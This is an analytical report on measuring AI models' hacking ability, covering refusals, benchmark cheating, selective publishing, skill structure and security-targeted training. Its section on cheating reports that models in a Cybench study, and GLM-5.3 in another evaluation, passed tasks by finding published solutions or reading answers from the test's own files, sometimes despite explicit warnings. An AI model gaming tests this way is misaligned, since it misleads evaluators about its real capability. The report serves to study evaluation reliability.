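A modest refusal rate can lower a model's estimated capability by more than the difference between the general and cyber scores of any model in the table. For example, a model that would solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but refuses one in five at random scores 48%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1, which is between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, this lowers the model's estimated capability by about five points.

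Refusals lower scores, so they can't directly explain why Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 did better than expected. They could explain this indirectly if the models used to fit the trend line refused some tasks and the new models didn't. Refusals would probably make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits, so closed models would lose more points if they refused such tasks more often.

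### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, examined this using 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. He ran 22 models once on every puzzle under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 attempts. The agents could search the web and run commands, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

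An AI judge checked every record for cheating, and a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any disagreements that remained. Looking up general information about a technique didn't count as cheating, but searching for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files did.

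With neutral instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only honest solutions. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. The neutral instructions didn't forbid web search, so many of these models broke no rule they had been given.

The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the share of attempts with any cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Models also switched from searching the web to looking for answers in the test's own files and settings.

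On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 26.1% and 41.5% corresponds to about seven ECI points. But if cheating raised every model's score by that much, the fit would mostly treat the benchmark as easier, and no model would gain a residual. Cheating creates a residual when some models do it more than others, or succeed at it more often. With 23 puzzles per model, one extra pass adds more than four percentage points, so differences between individual models in this study are noisy.

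How much cheating affects other results depends on the setup. Kouremetis cites an audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Dreadnode's agents could search the web for solutions to puzzles from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, which made cheating easy. Testing on an isolated machine or with new puzzles leaves fewer opportunities to cheat.

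Irregular also found problems in GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and violated instructions in separate evaluations. If its published scores include similar behaviour, its Cyber ECI without that behaviour would be below 160, and open models would be further behind on hacking than Epoch estimated.

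Cheating is a less likely explanation for Mythos Preview's lead on exploit-building tests, because both ExploitGym and ExploitBench check how the model succeeded. These checks would catch many shortcuts, but not necessarily an exploit the model remembered from its training data.

### Saturated tests

Residuals are hard to see on a nearly saturated test because differences in ability barely change the scores. On a test with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, models with capabilities of 162 and 165 have expected scores of 90.0% and 92.4%. If the difficulty is 165 instead, the expected scores are 42.6% and 50.0%, a gap three times as large. Many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which is one reason the models seemed equally good until ExploitBench and ExploitGym results were available.

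Using the wrong maximum score can be just as misleading. Epoch found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to work from, so it treats 95% as the maximum. A model that scores 90% has therefore solved 94.7% of the usable tasks. With a slope of 0.1 and no change in the test's difficulty, this correction raises the model's estimated capability by about seven points.

The same kind of correction matters much less when scores are low. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full attack with standard defences off, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum score. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5% to 26.9% and GPT-5.5's from 13.4% to 20.6%. With a slope of 0.1, the correction widens the gap in estimated capability between the two models only from 3.2 to 3.5 points. Epoch found that its results didn't depend on the exact maximum as long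 as it was at least 50%.

Epoch suspects its CyberGym correction is still too small, because the instructions don't make clear that models must trigger the particular flaw described. A strong model may crash the program in another way and get no credit. Since such a model already scores close to the maximum, a few such tasks could make it look several points weaker at hacking than it is.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

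Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench. If Z.ai had published only the CyberGym result, GLM-5.3 would have appeared to be the strongest of the three at hacking.

Suppose a developer runs ten cyber tests, each of which estimates its model's capability with a typical error of three ECI points. If it publishes only the three best results, the model will appear 3.2 points stronger on average than it is. Epoch's uncertainty interval wouldn't reveal this bias, because Epoch calculates the interval by resampling the scores it has, and the seven missing scores would lower the estimate.

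Tests that only one developer uses cause a different problem. OpenAI's 15 private ranges contribute results only from OpenAI models. If all of OpenAI's models were unusually good at hacking, they would do better on these ranges than their general scores predict. But Epoch's joint fit has no other developers' results to compare them with, so it could attribute the high scores to easy ranges rather than to skill. The index would then understate a lasting advantage shared by all of one developer's models.

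An outside organisation can avoid both problems by testing models from several developers and publishing every result. Epoch's index includes some outside tests, such as AISI's puzzles and ranges. A residual that appeared on both these and developers' own tests would be much stronger evidence than one that depended on a few figures from a launch announcement.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

A model can have a negative cyber residual because its general score overstates its ability. If a developer trains heavily on problems that resemble popular mathematics and programming benchmarks, the model may do better on those benchmarks than on new problems of the same kind. If this raises its results on half of the general index by the equivalent of six ECI points, its general score rises by about three points and its cyber residual falls by the same amount, even though its hacking skill hasn't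 changed.

Epoch's general index scores GLM-5.2 at 152.0, slightly below GPT-5.2 at 153.3, with overlapping intervals. CAISI independently judged the two models' overall capabilities similar, so GLM-5.2's general score is unlikely to be high only because Z.ai published its best results. CAISI's assessment is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model was trained to do well on public benchmarks, because such training would also raise its scores when others ran similar tests.

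Training of this kind can also inflate cyber scores. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench rebuilt with recent flaws, possibly because it had learned about the older flaws during training, although the newer ones may just be harder. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing GPT-6 Astra's drop with those of other models. Harder flaws should lower the scores of all models that did well on the original, but GPT-6 Astra's score should fall more than the others' if only it had seen the older flaws in training.

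## Whether cyber tests measure one ability or several

Models tend to rank similarly across cyber tests, but no study has shown that the tests agree more closely than general capability would predict. Where the rankings differ, the pattern suggests several smaller abilities rather than a single hacking skill. Security knowledge is the easiest to distinguish from the others. Long attacks on simulated networks may depend mainly on planning and persistence, which models also need for ordinary work.

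### Security knowledge and hands-on skill

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested models on security quizzes, capture-the-flag puzzles and small cyber ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They concluded that a model can know about security without being able to attack or defend. They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that made two of the models tested, alias0 and alias1. The table shows the percentages for models that took the puzzles.

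| Model | Four knowledge quizzes (average) | Basic puzzles | Cybench puzzles | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 79 | 67 | 14 | 30 |
| alias1 | 77 | 67 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 45 | 10 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 75 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 54 | 18 | not tested |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues emphasise how much lower models score on the practical tests than on the quizzes. That gap alone isn't evidence of two abilities, because the quizzes may just be easier. For example, under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 is expected to score 73% on a test of difficulty 140 and 27% on a test of difficulty 160, even though both tests depend on the same ability.

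The models' rankings on each kind of test are better evidence. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B scored almost the same on the quizzes, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench puzzles. The model with the best quiz average, alias0, solved fewer than half as many puzzles as alias1, a version with stronger reasoning. Quiz scores therefore do little to predict which of these models can hack, although only four of them took both kinds of test.

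The models also rank differently across the practical tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both sets of puzzles, and GPT-5 led on the ranges. But there were only ten ranges, so GPT-5's lead may be a single extra success, and the researchers used different agent software for puzzles and ranges.

CAIBench also includes contests in which two models attack each other's machines while defending their own. GPT-5 won 40% of its contests, alias1 won 25% and Claude Sonnet 4 won 20%. Only one model can win each contest, and about 45% of the contests were ties, so the average win rate had to be close to 27.5% however skilled the models were. The low win rates therefore don't show a further drop in performance, although the researchers treat them as one.

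Models' knowledge also varies by subject. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from websites that help people prepare for professional certification exams, which typically have a pass mark of about 80%. The leading models passed on questions for Cisco's networking exams. The best score on questions about configuring Fortinet's security products was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%, on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for protecting industrial control systems.

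Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the industrial standards, and Google's Gemma 3 models averaged lower than the Gemma 2 models across the certificates. Keppler and colleagues think the training data explains this, since the web has plenty of text about general security but much less about one company's products or a formal standard. If so, a model's specialist knowledge depends on its training data and can fall while its general capability rises.

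The individual scores are imprecise, however. The industrial test has 53 questions, so a score of 81% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The researchers also found that larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones on the hardest third of its questions, but they chose that third by how often the models failed, which would also pick out questions with a wrong answer key. The questions mostly concern setting up and protecting systems, so the results show that some security knowledge is separable, but not that it helps an attacker.

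### Agreement among question tests

A larger comparison is weak evidence for the opposite view, that almost all security questions measure the same thing. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 sets of security questions, and the first principal component accounted for 95.25% of the variance. But they standardised each model's scores across the tests, whereas the usual method standardises each test's scores across the models. Their component therefore mainly shows that the models scored high on the same tests and low on the same tests. Every model scored at least 85% on CyberMetric, a knowledge quiz, and none scored above 8.3% on a task that involves identifying the attack techniques described in a report. Differences that large would produce a dominant component even if the models had quite different strengths.

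Across models, scores on these tests correlate more strongly within the same kind of test than between different kinds. Two knowledge quizzes, CyberMetric and SecBench, correlate at 0.97. Two tests in which models assign a described flaw to its standard category correlate at 0.86. The correlations between the quizzes and the classification tests range from 0.28 to 0.65.

One shared ability can't easily produce these correlations. If it did, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that ability, as in Spearman's analysis of school subjects. The product of the two within-type correlations would then equal the product of two between-type correlations that together cover all four tests. The first product is 0.83, and the second is about 0.2.

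The split comes from the four models specialised in security. Among the six general-purpose models, quiz and classification scores correlate at 0.87 to 0.93. RedSage-Qwen3, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, came eighth of ten on the CyberMetric quiz but first on one of the classification tests, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four specialised models are this small, so they may lack broad general knowledge but have practised a particular task. The correlations are rough because there are so few models, but they suggest that abilities which rise together in general-purpose models can separate when developers train for one of them.

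Disagreement between tests can also come from scoring. Berriche and colleagues found that model rankings on two tests of rating a flaw's severity correlated only weakly (rank correlation 0.29), partly because the tests used different scoring rules. In another benchmark, the software stopped reading at the first line break, before the model Qwen3.6 had given its answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. When the researchers made the procedures uniform, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

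### Reasoning and small networks

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) compared quizzes with simulated intrusions on a larger group of 21 models. In the intrusions, a model chooses among three kinds of action, and its score is the share of machines it takes over. One network is a regular chain of 12 machines, and the other has a less predictable layout. The remaining six tasks cover security knowledge, malicious messages and websites, and finding and fixing flaws in code.

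The two intrusion tests correlate at 0.72, but their average correlates with the knowledge quiz at only 0.42. That second correlation rises to 0.64 without OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored an implausibly low 37.4 on the quiz. Some models still did very differently on the two kinds of test. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, slightly outscored Llama 3.3 70B on the quiz, but it took over no machines in the chain beyond its starting one, while Llama took over all 12. OpenAI's o1-preview had the second-best quiz score but did worse on both networks than a program choosing actions at random.

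DefenderBench also shows that a faulty measurement can make one skill look like two. Its two tests of spotting flaws in code correlate at only 0.31, although each draws on a collection of 27,318 samples, probably the same one. Five OpenAI models scored far below chance on one test but not the other, and excluding them raises the correlation to 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. They compared the two directly only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 81.7 without extended reasoning and 78.4 with it. Nearly all of the difference came from the less predictable network, where the score fell from 100% to 77%. The model did better on the quiz with reasoning, scoring 78.2 against 74.2 without it. A drop on one network is too little evidence that reasoning makes models worse at hacking, especially since reasoning more than tripled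 Qwen3-32B's Cybench score in Shanghai AI Lab's tests.

The researchers also asked nine ordinary models to think step by step before each action. On the intrusions, seven improved, one stayed the same and Llama 3.1 70B got much worse. The average gain was 2.3 points, though GPT-4o gained 17. On the other tasks, the average hardly changed. This is weak evidence that planning matters more for intrusions than for answering questions, because the average gain was small and the results varied widely between models.

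### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows a clearer contrast between technical skill and long operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each performed about as well as a closed model a few months older on 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. Both did worse than those closed models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network.

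| Open model | Comparable closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

V4-Pro's result is more striking because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best cyber models even when it was new. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Both open models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the text limit on the short tasks twentyfold and used its full set of 96, so the contrast isn't due to the short tasks originally having a much lower limit than the range.

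AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A third possibility is that long tests magnify small differences in the same skill. A model that has to complete 32 steps in a row will finish 52% of its attempts if it has a 98% chance of succeeding at each step, but only 19% if that chance is 95%. A test with 70 tasks could easily miss a gap of three percentage points, so V4-Pro may already have been slightly weaker than Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks.

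Other recent tests rank models in the same order on both kinds of work. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total.

| Model | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
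| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

These are averages over three attempts. In the single-attempt results, Opus 4.7 came second on the web applications but tied for fourth on the networks, so noise alone can make two tests appear to measure different abilities. Even in the averages, GPT-5.5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on web applications but scored more than twice as high on networks. Some of that gap may come from the agent software, which differed between the two models. Liu and colleagues also left out 12 network runs that Opus 4.7 refused to continue.

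The failures on these networks involved both kinds of skill. Models spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. After breaking into one machine, they often failed to search it for information that would lead them to the next. An experienced attacker would know where to look, but deciding what deserves attention and following up a partial success are also part of ordinary research and programming. Long sequences were also a problem on the web applications, where GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

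Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a model can complete a long attack without mastering the hardest technical work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach ExploitBench's final stage, running code of its own choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished the range in one attempt out of ten. But it ranked above GLM-5.2 and below the leading US models on both tests. A single ability could explain these results if reaching ExploitBench's final stage requires more of it than finishing the range.

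Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models less to basic security knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a confirmed result. Kimi K3 did well on self-contained technical tasks and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage attacks. It solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires original research on real targets. The skills Irregular found lacking also matter outside security, but the three suites contain no comparable work from other fields, so they can't show whether Kimi K3 has the same weakness there.

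### The effect of more computing power at run time

AISI's study of seven models offers another way to separate knowledge from persistence. AISI found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used at run time. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. A higher limit lets the model try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, without adding to what it learned in training.

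Newer models also did better with the same token budget. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, an improvement of about 0.45 steps a month. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would add 5.8 steps, equal to about 13 months of improvement at that rate.

This suggests that a model's performance on a range is limited largely by how long it can keep working productively. Security skill could still be important, because extra attempts help only if the model has promising things to try. AISI has since reported that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, which would be expected if persistence and skill multiply each other's effects. This larger benefit could equally come from better security skill, better planning or both.

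Performance also depended on the type of network. On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, the newest models in the study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The planning skill that helped Opus 4.6 get through much of a company network was of little use there, perhaps because the model lacked specialist knowledge or because the early steps were harder.

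### One factor, several or none

These results fit a picture of several small abilities on top of general capability better than they fit a single cyber factor. One is security knowledge, which varies with a model's training data and predicts practical skill poorly. Technical work on a single flaw may be another, and it may divide further, since Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities. Long operations form a third group, but the skills they add to the technical work seem mostly general.

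A single cyber factor remains possible. Models usually rank in roughly the same order across practical tests, and a modest shared ability could be hard to detect when quiz scores are near the maximum, scoring contains errors and samples are small. But general capability would also produce this ranking, and none of these studies adjusts for it.

The Shanghai AI Lab data are still the closest thing to a direct test. Adjusting for GAIA, which tests everyday research with tools, removed most of the correlation between two practical hacking tests, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that evidence, the practical tests may not measure a distinct cyber ability, only general skill at acting over many steps and knowledge of separate areas.

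The evidence lacks a comparison between long attacks and equally long work that involves no attacking. Researchers could test the same models on a cyber range and on an ordinary job on a similar network, such as moving a company's services to new servers, with the same tools, number of steps and token limit. If V4-Pro fell behind Opus 4.5 on both, its weakness would be in long work generally, but if it fell behind only on the attack, weaker security skill would be the better explanation.

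To look for a shared cyber factor, researchers would also need to add quizzes and short technical tasks, each matched with a counterpart from outside security. They would also need to test many more models than the seven in AISI's range study or the six in AgentCyberRange.

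## Whether training can move cyber scores on their own

Developers have tried to raise or lower a model's cyber skill separately from its other skills, and the clearest results show small effects. OpenAI trained an open-weight model on hacking puzzles, which improved its cyber skill very little. Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still solved 81% of a set of exploit-building tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the material. The widest gap between hacking and other skills is in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not train on cyber tasks. It found flaws about as often as Claude Mythos 5 but built fewer than a third as many working exploits.

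### Deep and contingent explanations

In its analysis of "Claudiness", Epoch AI offers two explanations for the single dimension found in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve a model at everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that are good at many things, so developers do all of that work.

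Training AI has sometimes produced skill at a single task and sometimes more general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text later beat systems built for particular language tasks.

A simple formula shows why a table of scores can't settle the matter. Suppose that a model's cyber skill depends on its general ability, G, and on how much of its training concerned security in particular, S:

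cyber skill = t × G + s × S

Here t is the amount of general ability that transfers to hacking, and s is what security training adds beyond that. In a purely contingent world t is zero, while in a purely deep world s is zero because security training helps only by raising G, as any other training would.

Suppose all developers give security a similar share of their effort, so that S is half of G in every model. Cyber skill then equals 0.9G whether t is 0.9 and s is 0, or t is 0 and s is 1.8. The two cases produce identical tables, and adding more models from developers with the same habits wouldn't distinguish them. But if one developer halves its security training and changes nothing else, its model's cyber skill stays at 0.9G in the first case and falls to 0.45G in the second.

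| Training choice | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| More general training, no security training | Cyber rises with everything else | Cyber doesn't move |
| More security training only | Cyber rises only if everything does | Cyber rises alone |
| Less security training only | Cyber falls only if everything does | Cyber falls alone |

In real models, t and s are probably both above zero. If a model gets better at hacking even though its developer left security out of its training, that is evidence about t. Causal separability depends on s, and comparing two versions of a model that differ only in security training provides evidence about it.

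Epoch AI leaned slightly towards the contingent explanation because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, but it called this weak evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though Epoch noted that training on one industry's tasks could still improve a model at others. It also suggested checking whether scores on an unfamiliar kind of test follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tests are unfamiliar. The same problem applies to hacking, because most developers don't say how much security material they use in training.

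The question was still open in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), although two of the results it mentions favour transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from a secret Epoch game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a test of writing large software packages from scratch, models do nearly as well in languages with little training data as in common ones. Epoch also says that gains on its general index may largely reflect how long a model can reason coherently. If so, hacking should benefit more than most skills, because long attacks depend heavily on keeping track of a plan.

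### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

The best case for the deep explanation is Claude Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability to build exploits a step-change over earlier models. Anthropic's security researchers said they had not explicitly trained it for this. They described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, so hacking was not the only skill that improved sharply.

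If this account is right, t is large, and a developer that trains a model to program better will also make it better at hacking, even unintentionally. But "not explicitly" leaves open the possibility that there are security tasks among the thousands of ordinary programming tasks a model practises on. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* restated the phrase as a claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all, which Anthropic's wording doesn't establish.

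Code, reasoning and autonomy are also only part of general capability. A model could improve at all three without improving at geography or video understanding. Anthropic's explanation therefore fits the view that hacking ability tracks skill at ordinary agent tasks, as it did in Shanghai AI Lab's data, at least as well as it fits the view that a single ability improves performance on everything.

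Mythos Preview probably gained more in hacking than in general capability, possibly because a complete attack involves many steps. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those components into a whole attack. Slight improvements at each step, as on a 32-step range, could add up to a large jump without any special cyber ability. Checking this would require a second version of Mythos Preview, trained in the same way but without security tasks.

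### OpenAI's attempt to train a hacker

OpenAI ran something close to the reverse experiment in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can continue training an open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars and used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

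For hacking, Wallace and colleagues gave the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, further training on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. They then tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not trained on, and on five cyber ranges. The model could browse the web, but they blocked sites with solutions and saw no cheating.

The comparison model was gpt-oss before this extra training. The trained version did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the ranges, both versions scored 0% unless they received hints, as did o3, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time. On every cyber test, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

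Other ways of getting more out of the model did little better, adding at most four percentage points. Imitating successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model brought no improvement. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained model fell short of "High", the level of cyber capability at which OpenAI considers a model able to add significantly to existing risks of severe harm.

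The model's failures are more informative than its scores. It misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues classed most of the failures as general agent weaknesses rather than gaps in security skill. The model had already had extensive agent training, so they were not surprised that more hacking practice added little. This is expected if t is large and s is small.

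The same study got much larger gains in biology, mostly from removing refusals and from better use of web browsing. Neither change could help much with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of cases. The larger gains therefore don't show that biological skill is easier to raise on its own.

The first of two gaps in the evidence concerns general scores. A version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed scored about as well as the original on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For the versions with extra training in one field, Wallace and colleagues reasonably expected targeted gains without dramatic shifts in general ability, but they did not measure this. The gap matters less because the cyber gain was too small to need much explaining.

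The size of the training set is a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as fairly small and incomplete, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. A few hundred puzzles may be too few to change a model much. Alternatively, gpt-oss may already have learned most of what it can from such puzzles, in which case more would add little even if earlier security training had been essential. The study is good evidence that this kind of extra training has a small effect on this kind of model, but only weak evidence that s is near zero in general.

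Models that companies build as security specialists don't show whether training can move cyber scores separately from general ones. RedSage-Qwen3's results suggest that specialised training can make a small model excellent at one narrow task, but alias1, another specialist, still trailed the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hacking puzzles. To measure the effect of security training, researchers would need cyber and general test scores for the same starting model without it.

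### Claude models with less cyber training

In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that it tried to make the model selectively worse at hacking and that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Anthropic gives no score for a version trained without those efforts, so the nearest comparison is with the previous model, Opus 4.6.

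Opus 4.7 has greater general ability than its predecessor. Anthropic reports notable gains in software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks, along with better vision and better results on a range of benchmarks. Cyber skill, however, seems to have stayed about the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, judges the two models similar in cyber skill, and Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than its predecessor.

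If t is large, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at hacking. A flat cyber score could therefore mean that Anthropic's training cancelled the gain expected from general improvement. But the training may have made Opus 4.7 less likely to persist with an attack without reducing its ability to carry one out, which would fit its short attempts on ExploitGym. Anthropic also released the model with software that detects and blocks high-risk cyber requests, which could lower the public version's scores.

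Tokenization could also affect the comparison, because Opus 4.7 turns the same text into as many as 1.35 times the tokens that Opus 4.6 does. Under the same token limit, Opus 4.7 could have room for as little as 74% as much text. This can't explain its ExploitGym result, because ExploitGym limits time rather than tokens, but it could lower the model's scores on many other cyber tests.

Anthropic left cyber training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to the model's system card, any cyber skill it has "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also left cyber training out of the previous model, Opus 4.8, yet cyber performance still rose from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. General scores also rose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on an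 internal organic chemistry test and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks.

This is better evidence for transfer than the account of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic says it withheld cyber training from both models. If it did, something else must have produced the gain. The cause may have been better coding, computer use and performance on long tasks rather than general ability as such, since these skills improved most and are the ones a hacking agent needs most.

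The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to fit into a deep world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead of it on some. Quartz reports that in Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%. But Opus 5 produced only 4 working exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If the two models were equally good at building exploits, a split of the 17 at least this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in twenty.

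Mowshowitz attributes part of the gap to the missing cyber training, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the omission as deliberate. Finding a flaw is much like careful code review, which Opus 5's training would have included anyway. Turning a flaw into an exploit has fewer counterparts in ordinary programming, so this is plausibly where security training matters.

Anthropic's explanations for its models are hard to reconcile, however. It says that Mythos Preview became good at building exploits without explicit training. If the same is true of Mythos 5, a lack of explicit training can't explain why Opus 5 is weaker. The Mythos models may have practised on security tasks that Anthropic didn't count as explicit cyber training and later kept out of Opus 5. Or the difference may have little to do with security. Opus 5 is faster and costs half as much as Fable 5, which Anthropic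 released alongside Mythos 5. It may therefore be a smaller model that does worse on the longest and most intricate problems of any kind. Testing the models on equally intricate work outside security would help to decide between these explanations.

### Removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published scores for one model with and without security material in its training, a comparison missing from Anthropic's announcements. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the released version and kept the general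 coding tasks.

Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be a fair description of Moonshot's intentions, but the model's training still included security tasks. Anthropic's phrase about Mythos Preview leaves open the possibility that the same was true of that model.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to run code of its choice with standard defences on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other models.

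| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the only test sizes below 100 that could produce all four figures are multiples of 21. With 21 tasks, removing the security material reduced the number solved by two, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. With 42 tasks, the difference would be four, which is still weak evidence.

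If the drop is real, though, it isn't trivial. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a fall from 90.5% to 81% corresponds to about eight points on Epoch's general index, and with ARC-AGI's steeper slope of 0.21, it would still be about four. Both figures are larger than the differences between the leading models' general and cyber scores. But chance results on a couple of tasks could produce a drop this large.

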